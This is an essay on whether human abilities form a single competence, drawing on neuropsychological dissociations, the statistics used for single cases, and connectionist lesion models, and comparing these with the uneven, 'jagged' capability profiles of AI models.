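# Brain injury, savant skills and learning disorders as evidence that human abilities can come apart

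## What it means to say that human competence is one thing

When psychologists give a large group of people separate tests of remembering a list, reading aloud, doing sums and recognising a face, those who score well on one tend to score well on the rest. Yet since the nineteenth century neurologists have described patients who lost one ability and kept another. Paul Broca's patients could no longer speak but understood what people said to them, while Carl Wernicke's patients produced jumbled speech and could not understand what others said. Some people with a developmental disability calculate or draw far better than their general level would suggest, and some bright, well-taught children have lasting trouble learning to read. Psychologists have long asked how closely human abilities are linked. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because people often describe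 AI models with very uneven abilities by contrast with the human mind.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, drew that contrast in July 2024, when he wrote of the "jagged intelligence" of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). In *Jagged Intelligence*, he observed that the best models of the time solved complex mathematics problems but made mistakes about whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger, or how often the letter r occurs in "barrier". Human capabilities, he wrote, "are all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood" (quoted in The Irish Times, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, 2026). The word "jagged" was probably not his own, since O'Toole (2026), writing to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a 2023 paper about AI's "jagged technological frontier".

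Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, made a more cautious version of the claim in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She wrote that in humans "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but that in AI it cannot. Her claim about humans covers only similar skills, and only what is often true of them. A good pianist can probably learn the organ, for example, but the claim implies nothing about the pianist's arithmetic.

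### Three claims

A reader could take either remark to mean any of three things, and arguments about AI slide easily from one to another:

- The correlation claim: people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.
- The even-profile claim: each person stands at about the same level on everything.
- The one-mechanism claim: a single mechanism produces all skills.

The invented scores below satisfy the correlation claim and break the even-profile claim.

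| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 40 |
| Ben | 40 | 30 |
| Chloe | 50 | 70 |
| Dan | 60 | 50 |
| Eva | 70 | 60 |

Both tests have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean) of 14.1, so their scores are directly comparable. The correlation between them is 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so knowing someone's vocabulary score helps predict their arithmetic score. But everyone in the table did better on one test than the other. Chloe is exactly average at vocabulary and the best of the five at arithmetic, and each of the others has a gap of ten points between their two scores.

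The size of such gaps depends on the correlation between the tests. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a person's result lies above or below the mean of a reference group, so Chloe's 70 in arithmetic becomes (70 − 50) / 14.1, or about 1.4. If two tests correlate at r, the gap between people's z-scores on them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). This is 0.89 at r = 0.6 and still 0.45 at r = 0.9, which is a very high correlation. It is zero only when the correlation is perfect. Individuals can therefore do noticeably better on one test than on the other even when the two are highly correlated across the group.

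The correlation claim also does not establish the one-mechanism claim. Cars with good brakes tend to have good sound systems because expensive cars have both, but the two share few working parts and either can fail alone. Schooling, nutrition and health could likewise make human skills correlate without a shared mechanism. Nor would a single mechanism imply an even profile. A person with one all-purpose capacity for learning would still have very uneven skills if she had spent ten years on chess and none on cooking. Skills that improve together "from birth to adulthood", in Karpathy's phrase, may also be only weakly related among adults. Shoe size and vocabulary both rise through childhood because both follow age, but among adults one is a poor guide to the other.

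Human correlation is also hard to compare with AI jaggedness because a correlation describes a population, while jaggedness describes a single system. Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI model's capability profile (the pattern of its scores across many different tasks) when measured against human performance. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) expresses these profiles as z-scores, with people as the reference group. In its worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above expert humans on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above and 0.47 below, so it was better on both and less uneven.

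Morris and colleagues grant that humans are "jagged" too, since no one is equally good at everything, so they use averages over many people as their baseline. But averaging hides the unevenness of individuals. The average member of the invented group scores 50 on both tests, though none of the five has an even profile, and any real person would look a little jagged by comparison. Karpathy moved some way towards this view in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025. He argued that LLMs are such a different kind of entity that thinking about them "through an animal lens" is a mistake, and he allowed that human intelligence is jagged in its own way.

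### The human template

The human template is the assumption that abilities which occur together in typical people will occur together in any competent system. In a 2017 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the habit behind this assumption: we see how a person performs one task and guess how well they would do at many others. Brooks has written elsewhere that when we make this guess about an AI system, it is usually "wildly overinflated".

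The habit is mostly sensible when applied to people, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a handful of questions exposes it. A set of questions is a "keystone" if, among all the ways humans interpret a concept, only the correct one gives the right answer to every question, and if the set contains no more questions than it needs. A person who passes an exam built from keystones therefore understands the concepts tested, but a machine that passes may not, because it may misinterpret them in ways humans don't. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly,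 it still failed in 40% of attempts to produce an example. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the argument about keystones does not depend on them.

That account concerns a single concept, but Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, model how people generalize from one task to another. In their Ability Model, an observer believes that the chance of success rises with the performer's ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Failure at an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and success at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. They note that the model implies that performers rank in the same order on every task. Ana and Ben do not, since Ben does better than Ana at vocabulary but worse at arithmetic.

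Systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, The Indian Express reported, and a few months later leading chatbots advised a man who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away to walk there. Observers who assume that competence is one thing in AI, as in people, will either trust the system with the errand because of the Olympiad result or doubt the Olympiad result because of the errand.

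*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition to infer broad competence from a narrow success, as when people credit a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans with general diagnostic skill, though it may fail on rarer diseases or different patients. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about how people generalise from one LLM answer to another. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, then could revise the estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so they do not treat a model's competence as a single thing. When they did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Respondents who saw a correct answer to an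 economics question grew more confident that the model would answer a basic arithmetic question correctly, but Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

People changed their opinions more after failures than after successes. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these changes, and it put the average chance of a change at 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. It predicted, for example, that people would be likely to change their minds about a complex chemistry question after a wrong answer to a basic question about colour, but not after a right one. The researchers warn that such readings do not hold universally.

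Dreyfuss and Raux tested both directions with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 outscored the average person, 82% to 67%, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard, about half as strongly as they expected this of a person. They also lowered their estimates more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. In a second experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some saw mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others saw answers on an unrelated subject. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second.

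On present evidence, the template affects people's beliefs more reliably than their behaviour. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with errors in either the simplest or the most complex ones, and then had them bid money to use it. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain. Errors on simple diagrams did, however, lower people's general expectations of AI more. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, some with a fork, so an error on a simple one may not have looked very foolish.

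### Competence and performance

The difference between competence and performance also complicates both inferences. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on one occasion under particular conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence more exactly as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study LLMs almost always look for the first kind of case and overlook the second.

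Large language models can fail at counting letters because they receive text in chunks called tokens. "Strawberry", for example, may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens this failure to a limit of perception. If that is right, the failure doesn't support strong conclusions about the model's other abilities. Test conditions can also mislead. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

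*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors in judging models. Anthropomorphism is reading human tendencies into a model too easily, and anthropodenial, the primatologist Frans de Waal's term, is dismissing a capacity because it does not look human. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for measuring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. An evaluator who excuses a person's slip as carelessness but counts the same slip by a model as incapacity has assumed, without checking, that human abilities are even.

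### Which evidence bears on which claim

Test batteries, sets of varied tests that many people take, bear directly on the correlation claim. Their central finding, called the positive manifold, is that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Statisticians summarise what the tests share as a general factor, or g. Because g is derived from the correlations, it adds no independent proof of a single mechanism. Some researchers hold that tests correlate less strongly among people of higher ability, a claim called ability differentiation. If they are right, one skill predicts another least well among the expert performers whom an impressive machine brings to mind. Brain-injured patients have little bearing on the correlation claim, because a few unusual people barely change the correlations in a population of millions.

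Researchers can use the same batteries to test the even-profile claim by looking at each person's scores separately. The extreme cases are people with a savant skill or a specific learning disorder. A savant skill is one far above a person's general level of functioning, in someone with a developmental or acquired disability. A specific learning disorder is a lasting difficulty with reading, writing or arithmetic that general ability and schooling do not explain. One such person is enough to refute the claim that everyone has an even profile, but researchers need ordinary people's scores to show that ordinary people have uneven profiles.

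The main evidence against the one-mechanism claim is the dissociation, in which a person has one ability impaired and another spared. On its own, this may mean only that the impaired task was harder. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern, and difficulty alone cannot easily explain both cases. The latent-capacity hypothesis also bears on the claim. It holds that everyone has savant-like abilities, which other brain processes normally hold back. If so, ordinary people have abilities that no ordinary test would find.

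Reasoning experiments can reveal differences within what looks like a single skill. In a content effect, accuracy changes with what a problem is about, even though its logical form stays the same. This challenges the even-profile claim, and it also raises the question of whether the reasoner lacks the competence or merely failed to show it.

All three claims have counterparts for AI. Researchers can correlate scores across many models as they do across people, and they can examine one model's profile as they would one person's. To study mechanisms, they can use ablation, switching off chosen parts of an artificial network to see which abilities suffer, whereas neurologists have to rely on injuries that happen to occur.

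## Studies of patients who lost one ability and kept another

Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist who had assessed brain injuries in veterans of the Second World War, introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Broca's and Wernicke's patients had already shown the pattern. Later researchers measured patients' abilities more carefully. They gave one patient many short tests, including some designed to rule out mundane explanations of the deficit, and compared the scores with those of healthy people.

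### Memory for the last few seconds

K.F. was about 17 when he crashed his motorbike, fractured the left side of his skull and lay unconscious for ten weeks. Warrington and Shallice tested him eleven years later and reported the results in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (1969). He understood speech well and remembered day-to-day events, but he could hardly repeat anything people said to him. He could repeat two digits, compared with about seven for most adults, and after several attempts in a row he sometimes repeated only one or none.

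Warrington and Shallice tested whether he had trouble hearing the digits. They read him lists of 20 digits at one per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He tapped for all 20 targets and for only one of the 60 other digits. When he had to tap for any country, colour or animal, he caught 28 of 30. To test whether he had trouble pronouncing a string of words, they let him answer by pointing to digits on a card, but this did not help with the longer strings. Printed digits were easier for him than spoken ones. The table gives the number of strings, out of 20, that he got entirely right.

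| Digits in the string | Heard, then repeated aloud | Heard, then pointed to | Seen, then repeated aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

K.F.'s long-term learning was normal. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, about 0.4 standard deviations below the average of 15.72 for 50 people in their twenties. He needed seven trials to learn a list of ten spoken words. Twenty control subjects took nine on average, and four of them had still not learned the list after 20 trials. Two months later K.F. recalled seven of the ten words without relearning them.

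People with severe amnesia, such as the patient H.M., have the reverse pattern. They can repeat a string of digits but retain almost nothing new. Warrington and Shallice described the two patterns as a double dissociation within memory. K.F.'s case challenged the idea that the short-term store is the mind's workspace, because a man with almost no such store should then have struggled to learn anything. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called the studies of K.F. the "most devastating evidence" against that idea.

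K.F. had other impairments besides his poor short-term memory. His verbal IQ was 79, though his performance IQ, which depends less on language, was 113. He searched for words, read single words at just under the level of a nine-year-old and spelled like a six-year-old. His score on a test of short-term memory may also have depended partly on his long-term memory, which was healthy. He repeated 8 of 30 pairs of digits correctly at two digits per second, but 29 of 30 at one digit every two seconds. Warrington and Shallice thought that the slower pace gave his long-term memory time to take over.

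### Two ways of reading a word

Brain damage can impair one part of reading aloud and spare another. Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling*, count the reading disorders it causes among the strongest evidence about how ordinary reading works. People with phonological dyslexia can read irregular words, such as "yacht", but have trouble with invented ones, such as "slint". People with surface dyslexia have the opposite difficulty, and often pronounce an irregular word as if it followed the rules, so that "pint" rhymes with "mint". Beauvois and Derouesné described the phonological pattern in 1979, and Shallice, Warrington and McCarthy described the surface pattern in 1983.

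The usual explanation is that readers have two routes from print to sound. One retrieves the pronunciation of a whole known word, and the other applies rules that link letters to sounds. Readers have no stored pronunciation for "slint", so they must use the rules, but the rules produce the wrong pronunciation for "yacht". Damage to either route leaves the reader dependent on the other.

Some phonological dyslexics, including one whom Elaine Funnell described in 1983, understood irregular words poorly even when they read them aloud correctly. They could hardly have been reading "yacht" by thinking of the boat and then naming it, as they would name a picture. This is evidence that they had a special route for known words that didn't depend on meaning. Surface dyslexics are more likely to read common irregular words correctly than rare ones, which suggests that some have lost only part of their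 store of known words.

### Faces and objects

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces, but some of them still recognise other things by sight. Riddoch describes a woman whose prosopagnosia came from brain damage. She could still recognise objects, even when she had to tell apart members of the same category, and she learned to recognise new kinds of nonface objects normally. Her case is hard to explain by saying that faces are simply harder to recognise because they all have the same layout and differ in small ways, while objects such as cups and chairs look very different.

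C.K. had the opposite problem. A closed-head injury had left him with dyslexia and object agnosia, an inability to recognise objects by sight, but he recognised faces normally. If recognising faces were just a harder version of recognising objects, he should have found faces at least as difficult. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition?*, ran nineteen experiments on him, using caricatures, disguised faces, faces altered to look older and tests of family resemblance. He did as well as the controls as long as the faces were upright and their features were in the usual arrangement. When the researchers turned faces upside down or broke them into pieces, his performance fell much further than the controls' did. He had therefore kept a rather narrow ability to recognise whole, upright faces. Healthy people probably cope better with inverted and broken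 faces because they can also use the processes that C.K. had lost.

Some of these patients have a less clear profile. Steeves cites several people with prosopagnosia and little or no trouble recognising other things, and several with the reverse pattern, but notes that prosopagnosia may also come with difficulty recognising objects or words. Geskin and Behrmann (2017) found the same split in the literature. A 1991 review by Martha Farah listed 27 cases of prosopagnosia without object agnosia, but many other studies point to a broader deficit. Easy object tests can make a deficit look narrower than it is, because a patient who can tell a cup from a chair may still fail to tell two similar cups apart.

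### Two ways of losing number

Adults who multiply 3 by 3 usually recite the answer more than they work it out. Most people never memorized subtraction in the same way, so they may have to think about the quantities. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen included this difference in their triple-code model, in which the brain represents numbers as written digits, words and approximate quantities. In a 1997 paper, they described two patients who fitted the model.

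*Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002) summarises two cases. One patient had damage deep in the left hemisphere and lost memorised facts such as 3 × 3, along with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers. But this patient could still compare numbers, judge which were close together, and do simple addition and subtraction. The other patient had damage to the parietal lobe, towards the upper back of the brain. He could read numbers aloud, write them down from dictation and answer 2 + 2 and 3 × 3. But he got 75% of simple subtractions wrong, answering 7 to 6 − 3, for example. He also made errors on 16% of questions about which of two numbers was larger, and on 78% of questions about which number lay halfway between two others, once placing 3 midway between 4 and 8.

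This second patient had no such trouble finding the midpoint between two letters, two days of the week, two months or two musical notes. He therefore understood what "halfway" meant, and his trouble was with numbers.

Dehaene also describes two people who could no longer read words after strokes in a visual region of the left hemisphere. When they read 44 pairs of two-digit numbers aloud, they made errors on 89% and 91% of the pairs, but both correctly pointed to the larger number in every pair. One read 78 and 76 as "seventy eight, seventy nine" and then correctly pointed to 78. Dehaene argues that the undamaged right hemisphere can recognise digits and judge their size but has no number words to name them.

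### When one patient's score is low enough

Neuropsychologists need a rule for deciding when a score is low enough to count as a deficit. They often have only five or ten healthy people for comparison. If they convert the patient's result to a z-score, they treat the mean and standard deviation of those few people as exact, and so make a low score look rarer than it is. John Crawford and David Howell proposed a better method in 1998, now often called the Crawford test:

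t = (x − mean) / (SD × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) come from n controls. The researcher compares the result with a t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with thicker tails than the normal curve, using n − 1 degrees of freedom. The tails are thicker when the control group is smaller, so the patient's score has to be more extreme to count as abnormal.

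Suppose ten controls have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a patient scores 22. Then t = (22 − 50) / (10 × √1.1), or about −2.67. The probability is about 1.3%, so roughly one healthy person in 80 would score this low. An ordinary z-score would be −2.8, with a probability of about 0.3%, which makes the result look roughly five times as rare.

Now suppose that the patient scores 33 on another task, on which the controls also have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. This gives a t of −1.62, and about 7% of healthy people would score as low. By the usual threshold of 5%, the patient has a deficit on one task and none on the other. This doesn't establish a dissociation, because both scores are poor and just happen to fall on either side of the threshold.

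To claim a dissociation, the researcher must also show that the gap between the two scores is unusually large. The Crawford formula works on the differences as well, since both tasks here have the same scale. If the tasks correlate at 0.6 among the controls, the differences have a standard deviation of 10 × √(2(1 − 0.6)), or 8.9. The patient's gap of 11 points then gives a t of −1.17, and more than a quarter of healthy people would have a gap at least that large in either direction. If the patient had scored 45 on the second task, the gap would have been 23 points and t would have been −2.45. About 4% of healthy people would have a gap at least that large. Tasks with different scales need a more elaborate version of the test, which Crawford and Paul Garthwaite published in 2005.

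BRI was a 45-year-old former secretary whose frontal and temporal lobes had shrunk, mostly on the left. Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Approximate quantities and exact number words*, gave her 54 simple multiplications, and she got 42 wrong. Most of her errors were the answer to the matching addition, such as "nine" for 4 × 5. She got only 9 of 54 subtractions wrong, but this was still 4.3 standard deviations worse than the controls, who made errors on about 2%. Both of her scores were abnormal, so the claim that she had lost one ability much more than the other depended on the gap between them.

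Lemer and colleagues compared differences of this kind with the same differences in 31 controls. They used z-scores because they considered the control group fairly large. With 31 people, the correction factor √((n + 1) / n) is only 1.016, so the choice has little effect on the size of the result.

The patient BRI had more trouble with multiplication than with subtraction, but so did the controls, so this result alone may show only that brain damage affects harder tasks first. LEC, a 76-year-old retired midwife with damage to the left parietal lobe, had more trouble with subtraction than with multiplication. She was also very slow at approximate calculation and had difficulty comparing arrays of dots, whereas BRI could do both. The triple-code model predicted these groupings, which is stronger support for it than an explanation devised afterwards would be.

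### Calculation without grammar, and language without reasoning

In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested whether people can lose language and still think. They studied three men with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. All three had severe trouble with grammar and could not reliably use word order to tell who did what to whom, so they easily confused "the man killed the lion" with "the lion killed the man."

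Arithmetic also depends on order, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. Brackets put one expression inside another, much as a clause sits inside a sentence. The three men had some difficulty with spoken and written number words, but they could still carry out the basic operations, including those where order matters, and solve problems with brackets.

The patients of Varley and colleagues could still calculate after losing the ability to work out the structure of a new sentence. This is compatible with the triple-code model, in which people store multiplication facts as words. "Three threes are nine" is a fixed phrase, and a patient may still remember fixed phrases after losing grammar, or find some other way to the answer. The patients are evidence that calculation can survive without grammar, which is a narrower claim than that it can survive without any language.

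In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that people can think without language. They reviewed studies of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, some of whom could still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what other people believed. Brain imaging of healthy people also supports the claim, because the regions that respond to sentences respond little during most of these tasks. They also argued that good language does not guarantee good thinking, since some people with intellectual disabilities or brain injuries speak fluently but have great difficulty reasoning.

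LEC is a mild example of this reverse pattern. She spoke normally and scored within the normal range for her age on naming pictures and listing words, but she did poorly on general tests, including a set of visual reasoning puzzles. She also had trouble seeing how the parts of a picture fitted together, which may partly explain her poor results.

A more basic limit of the aphasia studies is that the patients had used language for decades before losing most of it. The studies show that an adult can still calculate or reason after that loss. But an ability can depend on another while it develops and become independent later, so a child may still need language to learn to do so.

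### Patients in groups

Single-case studies describe patients who were written up because they were exceptions. For *Common Behavioral Clusters and Subcortical Anatomy in Stroke* (2015), Maurizio Corbetta and colleagues instead recruited a large group of people who had just had a first stroke, without selecting them for any particular deficit. They tested the patients' movement, language, memory and attention within about two weeks of the stroke. Deficits tended to occur together in a few clusters, which accounted for much of the variation between patients. One cluster included language, verbal memory and spatial memory. Few of these patients would have shown a contrast like the one between K.F.'s repetition and his learning.

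The clusters do not show that language and memory share a mechanism. A stroke damages whatever one blocked or burst artery supplies, so neighbouring areas can fail together even if their functions are unrelated. Many of the strokes also affected the white matter beneath the cortex, where a small injury can cut connections between several distant regions. Corbetta and colleagues found that such disconnection contributed to the deficits and to the correlations between them. Their patients were also in the first weeks after a stroke, when swelling and poor blood flow can disturb areas that later recover, whereas K.F.'s injury was eleven years old.

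Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found a different reason why deficits might occur together. Their 2010 study, *Fluid Intelligence Loss Linked to Restricted Regions of Damage within Frontal and Parietal Cortex*, covered 80 patients with injuries in various parts of the cortex. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which psychologists measure with puzzles that require little prior knowledge. In brain scans of healthy people, a set of frontal and parietal regions becomes active during these puzzles and many other demanding tasks. Among the patients, damage to those regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not. Damage to those regions will probably impair several abilities at once, because many tasks use them.

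In 2018 Woolgar and other colleagues, including Fedorenko, asked whether these patients had really suffered damage to language. The language areas lie close to the regions that support problem-solving, so one injury can easily affect both. In *Fluid Intelligence Is Supported by the Multiple-Demand System Not the Language System*, they estimated how much damage each patient had in each network. Damage to the general problem-solving network predicted the loss of fluid intelligence, and damage to the language network did not. Only damage to the language network predicted the loss of verbal fluency, which they measured by having patients list as many words as possible. These results agree with the single cases of aphasia, and the patients had not been selected for a striking contrast between language and reasoning.

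Together, the group studies suggest that brain injury can impair one ability or many, depending on where the damage is. K.F.'s score on a set of reasoning puzzles was just below average for his age, so a general decline cannot explain why he could repeat only two digits. Researchers trying to establish a specific deficit look for patients like him and tend to pass over those whose abilities have all declined. For example, the well-known finding that people with amnesia have a normal digit span applies to those whose intellect is otherwise intact.

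### How the striking cases reach the journals

This selection makes double dissociations easier to find. If 1,000 patients took two tests with normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.6, about 25 would have standardized scores at least two standard deviations apart, roughly half in each direction. A researcher who saw all 1,000 could publish a double dissociation using the two patients with the largest gaps in opposite directions, and readers would not hear about the other 998. With 20 tests, there are 190 pairs to search, which makes a double dissociation even easier to find. A significance test on the published patient does not correct for this, because it assumes that the researcher chose the patient and the two tests before seeing the scores.

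The best cases withstand the objection that a patient's uneven scores on two tests arose by chance, because the researchers followed the first surprising result with new tests. A chance difference would have shrunk when they tested the same abilities in other ways. K.F. failed to repeat spoken numbers, letters and words across repeated blocks of trials, and C.K. took part in nineteen experiments.

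Humphreys and colleagues report a related complaint from researchers outside the field, who see so many dissociations, often between single patients, that any pattern of deficit seems possible. Their example is neglect, in which a person with brain damage fails to respond to things on one side. Some patients neglect nearby objects but not distant ones, and others do the opposite. A critic may suspect that such differences come from a patient's earlier interests or unusual learning history and reveal little about minds in general. Case reports seldom include the pre-injury scores that could settle the matter.

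The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often people lose one ability and keep another. Using them to estimate this would be like estimating how often planes crash from newspaper reports. They are better evidence of what is possible, since one thoroughly tested patient is enough to show that a person can learn a list of words while being almost unable to repeat a list.

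## What a double dissociation can and cannot prove

Suppose two tasks use the same mental resource. Task A needs 0.3 units of it, and task B, which is harder, needs 0.7. A healthy person has 1 unit and can do both. A patient with only 0.5 units left can still do A but not B, even though both tasks use the same resource.

No amount of loss produces the reverse pattern, in which a patient fails A but can do B, because anyone who fails A has less than 0.3 units and B requires at least 0.7. A second patient with this pattern therefore counts against the idea that both tasks depend on one resource. Many neuropsychologists have gone further and taken a double dissociation as evidence that the mind has separate modules, components that each do a particular job and can break down independently.

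### What the argument assumes

Patients rarely pass or fail a task outright, and graded scores make the argument easier to get wrong. Tim Shallice showed how in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), and the philosopher Martin Davies restates the point in *Double Dissociation* (2010). The invented scores below are for two tasks that share one resource. Scores on task A fall slowly at first and then sharply, while scores on task B fall steadily.

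| Resource left | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 95 | 70 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |

If tasks A and B depend on the same resource, a patient with 70% of it left may do better on A than on B, while a patient with 30% left may do better on B than on A. The second patient has only lost more of the resource and does worse on both tasks, but the pattern looks like a double dissociation. Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts. To rule them out, researchers have to compare the patients with each other and show that the first does better on A and the second does better on B. A single resource cannot produce this result, because each patient would need to have more of it left than the other.

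Even this stricter test assumes that everyone's abilities were organised in the same way before the injury. If the second patient had always found A harder than B, needing 0.7 units for A and 0.3 for B, one resource could explain both patients. A proofreader and a bookkeeper might well differ in whether they find spelling or sums harder. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, made this assumption explicit, along with the assumption that injury only removes parts of a healthy mind and never adds anything new.

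The test also assumes that having less of the resource never improves performance. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in 1988 that a single process could produce a double dissociation if it helped one task and hindered the other. They proposed looking for a further pattern they called a reversed association. Suppose one patient scores 90 on A and 40 on B, another scores 40 and 90, and a third scores 30 on both. A process that always helps A and hinders B could explain the first two patients, but it could not make the third score lower than the first on both tasks.

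Christopher Kello and colleagues built an artificial neural network in which one setting had opposite effects of this kind. Such a network consists of simple units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. As Davies describes it, they trained the network until it got every training item right, then changed how strongly the units in its middle layer responded to their input. When the response was weak, the network did better on new items, which stood in for invented words such as "slint", than on exceptions to the rules, and when it was strong, the network did better on the exceptions. In *Surface and Phonological Dyslexia*, Sibley and Kello reproduced the main features of both reading disorders in two networks that had no separate parts for whole words and for letter-sound rules.

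### Plaut's reading network

Results from two patients with reading disorders pass Shallice's stricter test. CAV could read more abstract words than PW (55% against 13%) but fewer concrete words (36% against 67%). A natural explanation is that the brain handles the two kinds of word in different places.

The psychologist David Plaut offered a different explanation in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). He used a network that he and Shallice had developed in *Deep dyslexia* (1993) to study patients who misread words as others with a related meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". According to Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), the network had 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, and it learned to read 40 words.

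The network worked out a word's meaning in two stages. Signals first passed from the letter units through a middle layer of ten units to the meaning units, which produced a rough version of the meaning. The meaning units then exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, which pulled the rough version towards the exact meaning of a word the network had learned. Plaut and Shallice had given concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, assuming that people know more about what concrete things are like. Because of these extra features, the clean-up stage learned to pull more strongly towards the meanings of concrete words, while abstract words depended more on the accuracy of the first stage.

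Plaut then removed 20% of the connections from the letter units to the middle layer. The network became very bad at reading abstract words but kept much more of its ability to read concrete ones, because the clean-up stage could often correct a poor first attempt at a concrete word. When he instead removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, concrete words suffered more than abstract ones, because the network had relied more on the clean-up stage to read them.

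Neither kind of word had its own module, since the network used all its connections for both. Extending the resource example shows how this works. Suppose reading abstract words takes 0.7 units of the first stage and 0.3 of the second, while reading concrete words takes 0.3 and 0.7. A patient with half of the first stage and all of the second can read only concrete words. A patient with all of the first and half of the second can read only abstract words. The double dissociation rules out a single shared resource here, but a researcher who inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words would be wrong.

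Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's result is mostly about the meaning of "module". The two places Plaut damaged contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so someone using a loose definition could call each place a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term for something innate that works without access to the rest of the mind's information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition required neither property. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word altogether. But even on the loose definition, one module would make a first attempt and the other would correct it, and someone who had only the patients' reading scores would have little reason to think of that division.

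In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) tried to get the same result from a simpler design. They removed the middle layer and the clean-up units, so that letters connected directly to meanings and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always affected concrete words more than abstract ones. After damage to the connections from letters to meanings, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.

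Malharin and colleagues count this mixture as a double dissociation that comes from a single set of connections. That is generous, because they counted a network as having the reverse deficit if its errors were even slightly larger for concrete words, and they report that no network differed greatly from the others. A neuropsychologist would want to know whether the gap was too large to be chance. Malharin and colleagues have stronger evidence that the two kinds of damage usually have different effects, which agrees with Plaut's evidence.

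### Chance lesions

Plaut chose where to damage his network, but Juola and Plunkett (2000) argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that chance alone could produce a double dissociation. They used a network with a single route from input to output and found that lesions sometimes produced what looked like double dissociations. In their view, these were the two ends of a bell curve, in which most damaged networks perform about as expected, a few do unusually badly on one task, and a few on the other.

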